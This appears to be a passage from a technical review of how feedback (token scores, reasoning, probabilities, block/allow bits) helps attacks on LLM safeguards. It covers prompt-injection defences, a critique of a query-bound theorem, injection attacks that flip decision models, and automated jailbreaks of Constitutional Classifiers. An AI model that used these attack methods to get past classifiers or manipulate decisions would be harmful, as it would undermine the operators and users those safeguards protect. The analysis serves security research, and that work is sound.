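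The filter's record of zero leaks is weaker evidence than the number of attacks suggests. The filter and the scoring system both check for exact matches, so an encoded or paraphrased secret could pass the filter and still count as no leak, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge. The attacker also had no partial successes to build on, because every reply scored zero. An attacker with a better way of recognising leaks might have made more progress.

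Combining all the defences except the output filter also worked better than the headline result implies. In 5,000 attempts, 23 replies leaked something, but the highest leak score was 0.10. Leaking one secret would have scored 0.30, so the scoring system detected only fragments of the instructions or the assistant's name.

Nasr and colleagues left out another group of defences that do not depend on the model's judgement. In these systems, such as CaMeL, an agent plans its actions before it reads any outside material, so a planted instruction cannot change the plan. The search attack would have been certain to fail in most of their test cases. Nasr and colleagues note that such systems suit only some tasks and make agents less useful. The twelve defences are therefore not a representative sample of what a developer could use. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection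 in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes testing defences that control an agent's actions from outside the model against an attacker who knows the rules and optimises against them. It reports that the outcome against a strong attack of this kind is still unknown.

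## An experiment on bits leaked per query

The re-test of twelve defences changed feedback, attempts and knowledge of the design together. In *Bits Leaked per Query* (October 2025), Kaneko and Baldwin instead varied how much each reply reveals and counted the queries an attack needed. They also proposed a formula for the fewest queries any attacker could need, given the information in each reply. Their measurements suggest that attacks need far fewer queries when replies reveal more, but the formula is wrong for yes-or-no targets, which they say include jailbreaks.

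### Mutual information

The formula uses mutual information, which is the average amount by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let $T$ be the fact the attacker wants to know and $Z$ the reply. Then

$$I(Z;T) = H(T) - H(T\mid Z),$$

where $H(T)$ is the attacker's uncertainty before the reply, in bits, and $H(T\mid Z)$ is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. An equivalent formula compares how often a reply $z$ and a fact $t$ occur together with how often they would coincide by chance:

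$$I(Z;T)=\sum_{z,t} p(z,t)\,\log_2\frac{p(z,t)}{p(z)\,p(t)}.$$

Suppose a fact is equally likely to be true or false, so that $H(T)$ is 1 bit. A yes-or-no reply that is right 90% of the time leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty, so it carries 0.531 bits. A reply that has nothing to do with the fact carries zero bits, however long it is. No reply can carry more than the attacker's initial uncertainty, so the limit for a yes-or-no fact is 1 bit.

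### The experiment

Kaneko and Baldwin tested GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2 and two Llama 4 models, all of them now well behind the best systems. The attacks had three kinds of goal:

- **System-prompt leakage:** extract the hidden instructions that a developer has given the model.
- **Jailbreak:** get a harmful answer.
- **Relearning:** recover a Wikibooks article that the researchers had made the model forget, given only its title.

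Extracting a prompt or article counted as a success if the extracted text scored at least 0.80 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much its wording overlaps with the original. A jailbreak counted as a success if OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged the reply as harmful. This is a looser test than Franco's panel of five judges, because a classifier can flag a reply that wouldn't help an attacker.

The attacker saw the text of the reply alone, the text with the model's scores for each token, the text with the model's written reasoning, or all three. Each attack could use up to 2,000 queries.

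Kaneko and Baldwin call feedback-guided attacks adaptive and blind attacks non-adaptive. Their non-adaptive attack reworded a prepared instruction until one version worked. Their two adaptive attacks were GCG and PAIR. GCG changes a string of text piece by piece, keeping the changes that make the model more likely to comply. In PAIR, a second language model reads the reply and then rewrites the request.

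Nobody can calculate the mutual information directly, because a model can produce too many possible replies. The researchers instead trained a few extra layers on top of RoBERTa, an older language model, to tell genuine pairs of reply and outcome from mismatched ones. The better the resulting model does this, the more the replies reveal about the outcome. The researchers used three estimators, each designed to give a lower bound on the true value, and took the highest estimate.

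With text alone, the adaptive attacks needed roughly a thousand queries. Adding scores reduced this to about a hundred, and adding reasoning to a few dozen. The paper is not consistent about these figures. The results section reports that revealing both scores and reasoning reduced the number of queries about tenfold, while the conclusion says that the median for jailbreaks fell from "thousands of queries to tens", which is hard to reconcile with a cap of 2,000.

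The researchers also made the models' output less random by lowering the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.3 and restricting the choice of tokens. Both changes reduced the estimated leakage and increased the number of queries.

### The slopes

To relate the number of queries $N$ to the information per query $I$, Kaneko and Baldwin fitted

$$N = C\,I^{\beta}.$$

This is a straight line with slope $\beta$ on a graph with logarithmic scales. A slope of $-1$ means that doubling the information halves the number of queries, and a slope of 0 means that the information makes no difference.

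| Model | Adaptive slope | Smallest p-value against a slope of −1 | Non-adaptive slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | −1.00 | 0.978 | −0.32 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −1.03 | 0.854 | −0.22 |
| OLMo 2 32B | −0.98 | 0.881 | 0.04 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −0.98 | 0.230 | 0.11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.97 | 0.393 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −1.03 | 0.039 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o mini | −1.01 | 0.459 | 0.26 |

Each slope is an average over tasks, and each p-value is the smallest from the separate regressions for those tasks. A small p-value means that the data would be surprising if the true slope were $-1$. Kaneko and Baldwin incorrectly summarise the adaptive results as $p > 0.05$ for all seven models, since the value for DeepSeek-R1 is 0.039. That value is weak evidence against a slope of $-1$, because three tasks and seven models could give 21 regressions, and chance would produce about one value below 0.05 among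 them. The high p-values show only that the data are compatible with $-1$, and the slopes are reported without confidence intervals, so readers cannot see which other values would fit.

### The claimed minimum

Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance of error that the attacker will accept. Kaneko and Baldwin claim that every attacker needs at least

$$N \geq \frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I}$$

queries, where $I$ is the information from the most revealing query available. For an error of 1%, the top of the fraction is 6.64 bits.

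Their proof starts from Fano's inequality, which limits how accurately anyone can infer a fact from a given amount of information. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain the intuition: to make the chance of error small, the information received has to come close to the initial uncertainty. For a yes-or-no fact, the inequality gives

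$$N I \geq H(T) - h(\varepsilon),$$

where $h$ is the yes-or-no uncertainty function used earlier for one-bit feedback. The right-hand side can never exceed 1 bit, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

Kaneko and Baldwin's proof reaches this point and then replaces $h(\varepsilon)$ with $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$, which is larger, so the result weakens to $NI > H(T) - \log_2(1/\varepsilon)$. For a yes-or-no fact and any $\varepsilon$ below one half, the right-hand side is negative, so the inequality puts no limit on $N$. They instead conclude that $NI \geq \log_2(1/\varepsilon)$, which does not follow.

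A counterexample shows that the conclusion is false as well as unproved. Suppose a fact is equally likely to be true or false, and a reply about it is wrong one time in 1,000. The reply carries $1 - h(0.001) = 0.989$ bits. If the attacker accepts the reply, the chance of error is 0.1%, so one query is enough to get below 1%. The claimed bound would require at least $6.64/0.989 = 6.7$ queries.

That reply is unusually informative, but the bound also fails when replies reveal very little. The table compares three kinds of reply, with a permitted error of 1%.

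| Kind of reply | Bits per reply | Minimum by Fano's inequality | Replies that are enough | Claimed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong 0.1% of the time | 0.989 | 1 | 1 | 6.7 |
| Wrong 40% of the time | 0.029 | 32 | 59 on average | 229 |
| Blank 97.1% of the time, otherwise always right | 0.029 | 32 | 34 on average | 229 |

In the second row, the attacker keeps a running count of yes and no replies and stops when one is ahead by 12. An attacker who must fix the number of replies in advance and then go with the majority needs roughly 130 replies. In the third row, the attacker waits for a reply that isn't blank and is then never wrong, although the claimed minimum number of queries for zero error is infinite. Replies in the two rows carry the same number of bits, but the attacker needs a different number of queries in each, so no formula based on $I$ and $\varepsilon$ alone can give the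 exact number.

The argument is sounder for a fact with many possible values, such as a hidden prompt. If there are $K$ equally likely candidates, and the replies are independent once the fact is fixed, Fano's inequality gives

$$N \geq \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 K - 1}{I}.$$

Kaneko and Baldwin derive this bound correctly, except that they treat the total information as exactly $N$ times the information in one reply. Scarlett and Cevher correctly state that the total is at most $N$ times that amount, and the bound still holds with this correction. For a random password of 8 keyboard characters, with a permitted error of 1% and 1 bit of information per reply, the minimum is about 51 queries.

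Kaneko and Baldwin then simplify this to $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)/I$ for large $K$, which gives a minimum of 6.6 queries for the same password. The simplified bound is true in this case but far too low, and it leaves out the length of the secret, which matters most. In their tests, Kaneko and Baldwin also accepted an approximate copy of the hidden text. That takes less information than an exact copy, and Scarlett and Cevher give a separate version of the inequality for it.

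### Whether the upper bound survives

Kaneko and Baldwin also claim that an attacker can get close to the minimum, at least for a yes-or-no fact that is equally likely to be true or false. The method is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. After each reply, the attacker updates the odds that the fact is true, and stops once the odds are strong enough in either direction. Their upper bound on the average number of queries is

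$$\mathbb{E}[N] \leq \frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I} + c,$$

where $c$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$.

This bound does hold, though the proof contains a mistake. The speed of the test depends on how much evidence a reply provides on average. If $p_1(z)$ and $p_0(z)$ are the chances of reply $z$ when the fact is true and when it is false, the average evidence from a reply when the fact is true is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

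$$D(p_1\|p_0)=\sum_z p_1(z)\log_2\frac{p_1(z)}{p_0(z)}.$$

This is about four times $I$ for the reply that is wrong 40% of the time, and about ten times $I$ for the one that is wrong 0.1% of the time. Kaneko and Baldwin incorrectly say that it differs from $I$ by a factor between 1 and 2.

The divergence is always at least twice the mutual information. The reason is that $I$ is the smallest value that $\tfrac12 D(p_1\|q)+\tfrac12 D(p_0\|q)$ can take for any distribution $q$, and choosing $q=p_0$ gives $\tfrac12 D(p_1\|p_0)$. Choosing $q = p_1$ gives the same result for the case in which the fact is false. Evidence therefore builds up at least twice as fast as the upper bound assumes, and

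$$\mathbb{E}[N] \leq \frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{2I} + c.$$

For small $\varepsilon$, this is about half the claimed minimum, so the corrected upper bound contradicts the lower bound.

The bounds assume that the fact stays fixed, that the replies are independent given that fact, and that the attacker knows how likely each reply is in either case. Someone probing an unfamiliar chatbot rarely knows those probabilities.

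The claimed formula comes from confusing two tasks. *Active sequential hypothesis testing* (Naghshvar and Javidi, 2013) analyses both together: narrowing down a large number of candidates, and confirming the leading candidate with high confidence. Mutual information determines how fast the candidates are narrowed down, while the Kullback–Leibler divergence determines how fast the leading one is confirmed. The formula takes $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ from the confirming task and divides it by the rate for the narrowing task.

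### Inferring a fact and finding an input that works

Even a correct bound of this kind would not apply directly to jailbreaks. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) distinguishes attackers who infer forbidden information from those who try to force a particular forbidden output. The bound concerns the first group, and jailbreakers belong to the second.

Kaneko and Baldwin treat $T$ as a fixed property of the target in their proofs, but for jailbreaks they define it as whether the attack succeeded, which can change with every prompt. An attacker who reads a clear refusal knows the value of $T$ almost perfectly but still has no jailbreak.

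Conversely, repeated blind attempts can succeed without teaching the attacker anything. If each attempt has a small, independent chance $p$ of success, the attacker needs about $\ln(1/\varepsilon)/p$ attempts to reduce the chance that they all fail to $\varepsilon$, or roughly 460 for a 99% chance of success when $p$ is 1%. Repetition alone therefore produces the logarithm that Kaneko and Baldwin attribute to leaked information. They say that an attacker who gets almost no information needs about $1/\varepsilon$ queries, but they do not derive this. Their abstract also describes the same cost as "quadratic".

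Scarlett and Cevher explain that a limit on inference carries over to another goal when anyone who achieves that goal can then name the hidden fact. This is true of password guessing, because an attacker who gets in knows the password, and roughly true of extracting a hidden prompt. It need not hold for jailbreaking. If 100 out of 1,000 possible prompts would jailbreak a model, an attacker who tries them in random order will find one after about ten attempts and still not know which of the others work.

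### What the slopes show without the theorem

The measured slopes do not depend on the theorem. Even if the theorem were true, it would not have predicted them, because a minimum does not determine how far above it a real attack will be. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) makes this point about Fano's inequality, which limits the best possible attacker but cannot directly predict how well actual attacks perform.

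Empirically, the attacks tested on these models needed about half as many queries in settings with twice the estimated leakage. This is good evidence that scores and visible reasoning greatly help an attacker who uses them, but it is less certain how much of the reduction comes from the feedback itself.

GCG relies on the model's likelihood of complying, which it took directly from the scores when they were available and otherwise estimated by sampling replies. If those samples counted as queries, part of the gap between text-only and score access comes from adapting GCG to work without its usual input. PAIR gives a cleaner comparison because it only passes the extra information to the model that rewrites the request, but the published slopes do not separate the two attacks.

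A different problem with the reasoning comparison is that GPT-4o mini and the OLMo 2 models wrote out their reasoning only because the researchers asked them to. Asking a model to reason can change how it answers, and so how easy it is to attack, whether or not the attacker sees the reasoning. A stricter test would have the model reason in both conditions and hide the reasoning from the attacker in one.

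The experiment's design made flat slopes likely for the non-adaptive attacker, so they are weaker evidence for the importance of feedback than they appear. This attacker ignored the scores, so revealing them raised the estimated information leaked without changing the number of queries. The query cap may have flattened the slopes further, because it made an attack that needed 3,000 queries indistinguishable from one that needed 10,000. The comparison does confirm that revealing scores is harmless when the attacker ignores them.

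The experiment does not show that an attacker has to adapt to benefit from richer replies, since an attacker with a fixed list of questions could still read the scores at the end. *Sequentiality and Adaptivity Gains in Active Hypothesis Testing* (2012) studies how to infer a hidden fact. In it, the lowest achievable loss grows with the logarithm of the penalty for a wrong answer whether the questions are fixed in advance or chosen along the way, and only the multiplier differs.

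The inverse relation may be partly a mathematical artifact. If an attack succeeds about once in $N$ queries, a reply can carry at most $h(1/N)$ bits about whether the query succeeded. This limit is 0.011 bits when $N = 1{,}000$ and 0.21 bits when $N = 30$, so anything that makes attacks succeed more often also allows a higher estimate of $I$. This effect would arise if the researchers estimated $I$ from replies collected during the attacks, but they don't specify where those replies came from.

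The estimates of $I$ are also uncertain. *The Security Budget of Code-LLM Prompt Hardening* (2026) applies one of the same estimators to a different problem and checks it against shuffled data. The study relies on the estimates to rank cases but not for their absolute values, and one of its information measures varied by up to a factor of three depending on technical choices. An error that multiplied every estimate by the same amount would not change Kaneko and Baldwin's slopes, but one that was larger for plain text than for scores would.

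### Later uses of the bound

The paper was a Spotlight at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The final version keeps both theorems, and the conference listing repeats the claimed minimum without a correction.

*How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (MBZUAI, 2025), an article from the researchers' university, suggests that companies could use the formula in product design, deciding how much to reveal and then setting a query limit to match. It acknowledges that the leakage estimates are approximate and that side channels such as response time could reveal more.

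Using the formula this way could give a company false confidence. If each reply about a yes-or-no secret is wrong 40% of the time, the formula implies that a limit of 200 queries would stop an attacker from reaching 99% accuracy, but 59 queries are enough on average. Underestimating the leakage would make the limit look even safer. The company can rely on a weaker claim, that $N$ queries reveal at most $NI$ bits in total. If $NI$ is well below 1 bit, the attacker cannot be confident of a secret that was initially equally likely to be yes or no. Even this does not guarantee protection against jailbreaks, since a blind attempt may work.

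In *Spore*, Cui, Yue and colleagues (2026) use the lower bound unchanged to study how private information leaks from AI agents. They note that a yes-or-no target limits the information to 1 bit per query. For longer secrets, they use a reference ceiling of 1.5 bits, which they based on observed results rather than theory.

The analysis also measures the information extracted per query by how quickly the chance that every attempt has failed shrinks. If independent attempts each have a 70% chance of success, each one multiplies that chance by 0.3. By this measure, the attacker extracts $\log_2(1/0.3) \approx 1.7$ bits per query, even if no attempt uses an earlier reply.

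## Decision models that return a probability for every answer

A decision model chooses from a list of answers that its operator fixed in advance, and returns a probability for each one. These probabilities are part of the product, whereas the scores in Kaneko and Baldwin's experiment were an extra that an interface might or might not reveal. A company can use a decision model to route a customer's complaint to the right team, or to judge whether a password-like string in published code is a real credential. The best-known decision model is TypeSafe's Jev. OpenAI offers a similar service, the Decisions API, which runs gpt-6-luna.

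Many operators use the probabilities to carry out any decision above a set confidence automatically and send the rest to a person. *JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a confidence gate. Because the model chooses from a fixed list, the output always has a valid format, but the answer can still be wrong. Outsiders often write the text that the model judges, so an attacker can add words that change the decision.

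### Fixed texts and a guided search on the same records

*JevBreak* (Birur, Kumar and colleagues, October 2026) tested seven decision models on 240 records from 16 tasks, such as routing complaints and triaging security findings. The team works for Enkrypt AI, a security vendor under the Anaconda name, and so has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses. They treated each wrong answer to a record as a separate target, which made 990 record-target pairs. The attacker could only add text to one field of the record. An attack succeeded if the model answered the original record correctly but gave the targeted wrong answer once the text was added.

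The first attack used nine fixed texts, with one query for each. In the second, a language model wrote additions for each pair of record and target. A search combined and revised these additions, keeping those that moved the probabilities in the attacker's favour. The search could use up to 256 queries per pair, and a fresh query had to confirm each success.

| Model | Decimal places returned | Fixed texts (average of nine) | Guided search |
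|---|---|---|---|
| JEV 1.14 | 2 | 6.3% | 31.6% |
| JEV 1.13 | 2 | 7.5% | 36.6% |
| strands-2B | 4 | 8.8% | 57.3% |
| clef | 4 | 16.1% | 69.1% |
| decider-4b | 4 | 9.9% | 78.9% |
| gpt-6-luna | 2 | 20.9% | 88.2% |
| GLiNER2.5 | 4 | 33.1% | 99.4% |

Depending on the model, a successful search took a median of 17 to 72 queries and cost between a fifth of a cent and two cents.

The table overstates the search's advantage because the fixed-text column averages the results of nine texts. Six of them were encoded versions of the other three, and encoding usually made them less effective. On gpt-6-luna, a bare command succeeded 1.2% of the time, while a text that added a false claim of prior approval succeeded 68.2% of the time. An attacker who happened to choose the second text would have trailed the search by 20 percentage points, rather than the 67 in the table.

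Birur and colleagues also measured the share of records that the model answered correctly and on which the attack could not force any wrong answer. Most of the drop in this share came from the fixed texts, which used no feedback. For JEV 1.14, the share fell from 99.2% without an attack to 55.0% with the fixed texts and 39.6% with the search. For gpt-6-luna, it fell from 95.0% to 6.7% with the fixed texts and 1.7% with the search.

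Other teams' fixed texts did much worse against Jev. In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) tried common prompt injections in 10,240 paired tests and changed no correct answers. A blind success rate therefore depends heavily on who wrote the texts, and a low rate may only mean that the testers chose poor texts.

### How much the probabilities add

The guided search had tailored text, more queries and feedback, and Birur and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of the three. They did not run a search that received only the chosen answer, without probabilities. Their query counts give a partial indication of how much the feedback mattered. Each search started with 16 additions that the language model had written before receiving any reply. On the six models other than GLiNER2.5, between 21% and 48% of successes took 18 queries or fewer, which is just enough to query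 the original record, try those 16 additions and confirm one. In these cases, the attacker needed the replies only to find out which addition had worked.

Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *JevOut*, ran the missing comparison between repeated independent attempts and guided search, using a different attack. This attack adds natural-sounding background sentences that leave the correct answer unchanged. On 508 decisions that Jev initially got right, a single attempt succeeded 16.9% of the time, up to 64 independent attempts 48.0%, and a guided search with the same limit 61.4%. Repetition without learning accounted for 31.1 of the 44.5 percentage points gained. The other 13.4 points came from the guided search as a whole, which could also combine up to four added sentences.

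To isolate the effect of the probabilities, the team ran two versions of the search on 140 of these decisions. One version used the probabilities to choose which earlier attempts to develop further, and the other used whether each attempt had produced the wrong answer.

| Queries allowed | Answer only | Probabilities | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 37.9% | 38.6% | 0.7 points |
| 32 | 47.9% | 50.0% | 2.1 points |
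| 48 | 52.1% | 55.7% | 3.6 points |
| 64 | 56.4% | 63.6% | 7.1 points |

The 95% interval for the last difference runs from 2.1 to 12.9 points. The advantage grew with the budget because the search has no failed attempts to refine at first, but can later use the probabilities to choose the more promising ones. The answer-only attacker also had some help from the probabilities, since Xu and colleagues had used them to choose the most likely wrong answer as the target. A third version reached 61.4%, so also showing the probabilities to the model that wrote the sentences brought no measurable benefit.

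Seven points is far less than the gap of 25 to 69 points between the two attacks in *JevBreak*, but testers can't apply a seven-point correction to other attacks. The *JevBreak* search used the probabilities in more ways, including to work out which parts of a text had an effect.

Accurate feedback can also be of little use to an attacker. In *Decision Hijacking*, Wu and Lim (2026) tested 510 cases in which Jev chose an AI agent's next action, and gave an attacker 24 queries per case that returned probabilities. The highest probability found for the attacker's action, averaged across cases, nearly doubled from 0.043 to 0.084, but the success rate rose only from 1.8% to 3.5%. The attacker could choose only among 72 combinations of prepared wording. It could use the probabilities to identify the best combination, but even that one rarely changed the decision.

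### Rounding to two or four decimal places

If a service rounds probabilities to two decimal places, any value below 0.005 appears as 0.00. An attacker who raises the target answer's probability from 0.0001 to 0.004 has made it 40 times as likely but sees no change. With four decimal places, the attacker would see the increase.

Rounding hides much less in the middle of the range. When Liu and colleagues sent Jev identical requests containing attacked emails, the probabilities varied with a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.04, already several times the rounding step. The *JevBreak* search also got around the zeros by using the rest of the reply, such as whether the leading answer was losing probability, until the target's probability was large enough to use.

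The *JevBreak* results do not show that rounding protects a model. The two JEV versions return probabilities to two decimal places and were the hardest to attack, but gpt-6-luna does the same and was the second easiest. The JEV versions also had the lowest success rates with the fixed texts, which did not use the probabilities, so they were probably more robust for other reasons.

Within each model, Birur and colleagues also compared success rates between two groups of pairs. In the first group, the target answer started with a probability below 0.01 while another answer had at least 0.99. They described these as cases where the attacker had no graded signal. Success was 26% on these pairs and 62% on the others for JEV 1.13, 11% and 60% for strands-2B, and 47% and 70% for clef. For gpt-6-luna, the rates were nearly equal, at 88% and 89%.

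A simpler explanation for these figures is that the model was most certain of the right answer on the pairs without a signal, so those pairs should be harder to attack whatever the attacker sees. Rounding to two decimal places cannot have caused the drop on strands-2B, which was the largest of all, or on clef. Both models return four decimal places, so an attacker could see many changes below 0.01.

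A proper test would take a model that returns four decimal places, round its replies to two, and repeat the same search. Three of the seven models ran on the team's own machines, so this would have been easy. The *JevOut* comparison suggests the effect on Jev would be small, since even hiding every probability weakened that search by only about seven points.

### One model behind two interfaces

Birur and colleagues also attacked gpt-6-luna through OpenAI's ordinary chat interface. The guided search succeeded on 88.2% of pairs through the Decisions API and 76.5% through chat. The chat attacker had a graded signal too, so the gap of about 12 points doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the probabilities.

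The Decisions API returned a probability for every answer, to two decimal places. Chat returned only a letter, so the team asked each question nine times and used the share of replies for each answer as an estimate of its probability. These estimates are much coarser because they move in steps of one ninth. If an answer has a true probability of 5%, it will be absent from all nine replies 63% of the time. The attacker still learns more than from a single reply, but has to make nine times as many calls.

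The Decisions API and the chat interface also differed in other ways. The API may add hidden instructions and special training. It also shows the model the names of the answers, which the attacker's texts used, whereas the chat prompt included only their descriptions. The chat attack had to win a majority of nine varied replies, instead of one nearly deterministic decision. The only evidence that both interfaces run the same model is that they report the same model name.

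When the team let the chat model reason before answering, the attacker's success rate fell from 76.5% to 61.3% at the low reasoning setting and 59.9% at the high one, even though the attacker still saw nine votes. Both drops are larger than the one between the two interfaces, from 88.2% to 76.5%, which could therefore easily have come from the model's behaviour instead of what the attacker saw.

### What the person who files a complaint can see

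*JevBreak* assumes that the attacker is the subject of the decision, or someone else who can write part of the record, and that the attacker sees every probability after every attempt. The first assumption is realistic, but the second usually isn't. For example, a customer who files a complaint sends it once and may later learn which team received it, but doesn't normally see that the model gave the billing team a probability of 0.71 and the fraud team 0.22.

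The assumption becomes realistic if the attacker can test texts on the same model beforehand. Jev and gpt-6-luna are commercial services, and anyone can download decider-4b. An attacker who knows which model a company uses, and can reconstruct its question and list of answers, can run the search privately and submit only the finished text. The company would see one complaint, so limiting attempts would not help. Texts that succeed once also tend to succeed again. Xu and colleagues resubmitted 100 successful texts to Jev ten times each, and 97 worked at least eight times.

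Public software makes this kind of reconstruction easier. Hu and colleagues tested Agentgateway, an open-source program whose official example uses Jev to block jailbreaks. They screened attacks they had developed on a different question against their own copy of the filter, then sent the original filter one that had passed. It got through in all three trials.

An attacker who knows the model but not the exact question can still prepare a text that works on many inputs. Liu and colleagues developed one text for each of nine document collections, using ten documents and up to 50,000 queries per collection. Without further queries, these texts changed 43% of Jev's correct answers on documents not used to develop them. On collections with different questions, they changed 18% on average, although one text changed 90% to 100% of the answers in five collections.

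If the attacker has to develop texts on a model other than the target, the success rate usually falls further. In *JevOut*, texts developed on one model succeeded on 21% to 31% of decisions by another, or 44% to 48% if the two had the same weights. The success rate also depends on the interface. When Birur and colleagues replayed texts from the Decisions API on the chat version of gpt-6-luna, only 28.0% worked.

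The guided-search rates in *JevBreak* therefore apply to an attacker who can test texts on a close copy of the deployed system. For a complainant who cannot, the fixed texts are a better guide, and the best of them is more relevant than the average. Losing the feedback would probably stop many attacks on JEV 1.14 but might stop very few on gpt-6-luna. In *Ranked but Not Stopped*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote a short note without querying any model and used it to change how gpt-6-luna classified news articles. It worked 99% of the time, compared with 100% on a different set of articles for a text found by searching with the probabilities. Feedback could therefore have added almost nothing, though the task was simple and the prompt did not warn the model about instructions in the articles.

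An operator can use the probabilities for its own confidence gate without showing them to customers, but response times may still reveal information about them. If automatic decisions arrive within seconds and human reviews take days, a complainant can tell whether the model's confidence was above the threshold.

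## Constitutional Classifiers tested by people and by an automated attack

A safeguard classifier in front of a chatbot usually reveals only whether it blocked the exchange, unlike a decision model. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers protect its Claude models from people seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Hundreds of people spent thousands of hours attacking the classifiers, and almost all failed. In late 2025, a government institute got past the classifiers with an automated attack that received one bit of feedback per query.

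### How the classifiers work

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what users may and may not ask for. For example, it permits explanations of school chemistry but not help with purifying restricted chemicals. They use a language model to generate many sample requests and answers from the list, add translations, paraphrases and versions written in the style of known jailbreaks, and train two classifiers on the result. The input classifier checks the user's request. The output classifier estimates, after each token the model writes, how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold.

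The team replayed a sample of prompts from its first human test to compare the layers of defense, and found that the classifiers prevented more harmful answers than ordinary safety training did. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to only about 16% of the prompts, because many participants had changed their questions so much that the answers were no longer harmful. Ordinary safety training lowered the rate to about 14%. Adding the input classifier lowered it to 2%, and adding both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%.

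Constitutional Classifiers are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which get detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues reason that a non-expert who wants to build a weapon needs many correct answers in a row and can't tell when an answer is wrong.

### Two contests

| | Private bounty programme | Public demo, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
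| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) | About 3,700 hours |
| Questions to answer | 10 | 8 |
| Verdict on answers | Pass or fail for each, then usually one retry | Automated grader, available throughout |
| Rewards | Up to $15,000 per report | $10,000 for the first to pass, $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One |

In the bounty programme, participants knew the system's architecture and could read Claude's replies. An answer passed if it earned at least half the marks of an unprotected model's answer. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions. One seemed to, but it depended on a bug that let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer. The system was a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so the result is weak evidence about the robustness of a version that customers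 would tolerate.

The public demo concerned chemical weapons and lasted a week. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), nobody answered all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic notes that its grader gave participants faster feedback than a real attacker would have. Someone trying to make a weapon can check an answer only by following the instructions, which is slow and difficult. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas on a live service it could investigate users who kept triggering them and fix weaknesses. Both choices made the demo easier to break than a live service. But no group of participants worked without the grader, so the demo can't show how much the feedback helped. A comparison with the bounty programme can't show this either, because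 the classifiers and the questions also differed.

### An attack that saw only whether it was blocked

Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, attacked the classifiers that protected Claude Sonnet 4.5 in November 2025 and the input classifier that OpenAI used with GPT-5. The team is based at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models. The only feedback the team's program received was whether the classifier had blocked each request.

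When the classifier blocks every attempt, the attacker can't tell from such replies which one came closest. If one attempt in 660,000 would succeed, the formula for $h(p)$ gives a total of about 21 bits for 660,000 replies. The same number of replies could carry up to 660,000 bits if "blocked" and "not blocked" were equally likely. The institute's method is to find questions whose answer is uncertain, so that each reply is informative.

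| Target | Average score without the attack | Average score with the attack | Best score within 50 queries per question | Cost of developing the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers | 0% | 25.5% | 39.9% | About $330 and 660,000 queries |
| Constitutional Classifiers, with better prompting | 0% | 68% | 80.4% | The same attack |
| GPT-5's input classifier | 0% | 75.6% | 94.3% | About $210 and 800,000 queries |

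The score measures how much of the dangerous information an answer contained, based on how many specific technical details from the question's rubric appeared in it. An average of 25.5% therefore doesn't mean that the attack worked on a quarter of the questions. The averages also cover only attempts that produced an answer, and they are lower when the failures are included.

The rows can't be used to rank the two companies' defences, because Anthropic supplied the questions for its own system and the institute wrote a different set for OpenAI's. The increase from 25.5% to 68% came from prompting Claude more effectively, for example by asking again, not from a better attack on the classifiers. Only the attack on the classifiers was automated, and the team got past the models' own refusals with a simple jailbreak that a person had found.

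The attack also worked on questions the team had not used to develop it. Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met the bounty programme's standard for a universal jailbreak and was the first fully automated black-box attack the company knew of to succeed against these classifiers.

Davies and colleagues compared their guided attack with blind random attempts on a much simpler classifier, a small OpenAI model instructed to answer "block" or "allow". The guided attack succeeded after roughly 25,000 to 30,000 queries, while the random attempts never succeeded. A simpler attack that also used the classifier's replies took about five times as long as the guided attack. All three faced the same target, so the failure of the random attempts is good evidence that repetition alone wasn't enough.

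Random text is a weak blind attack, however. The team didn't test a blind attacker who sends many well-written jailbreaks, and it ran the comparison only on the test classifier. The attack program saw one bit per query, but its designers had prior experience with the real system, which may have helped them. Anthropic had given UK AISI several versions of the classifiers to test before releasing Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

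### What the contests and the attack measured

The 339 people in the demo had just over 300,000 exchanges with Claude, or about 900 each. The automated attack used more than twice that total to develop one jailbreak. The people received much more informative feedback, since they could read whole answers and consult a grader. They also faced an earlier version of the classifiers and questions about chemistry instead of biology, so comparing the results doesn't show how much each kind of feedback helps. Still, the automated attack shows that an attacker with very little feedback can succeed if it can send many queries and uses the replies well.

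The $330 covers only the queries. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a summary of the study, says the method took months to develop. A researcher at a leading company then needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. The team also ran the attack on accounts exempt from bans. The company would probably have banned an ordinary user after the repeated flags. The exemption let the team measure the classifier by itself, but the results don't show whether an outsider could have completed the attack.

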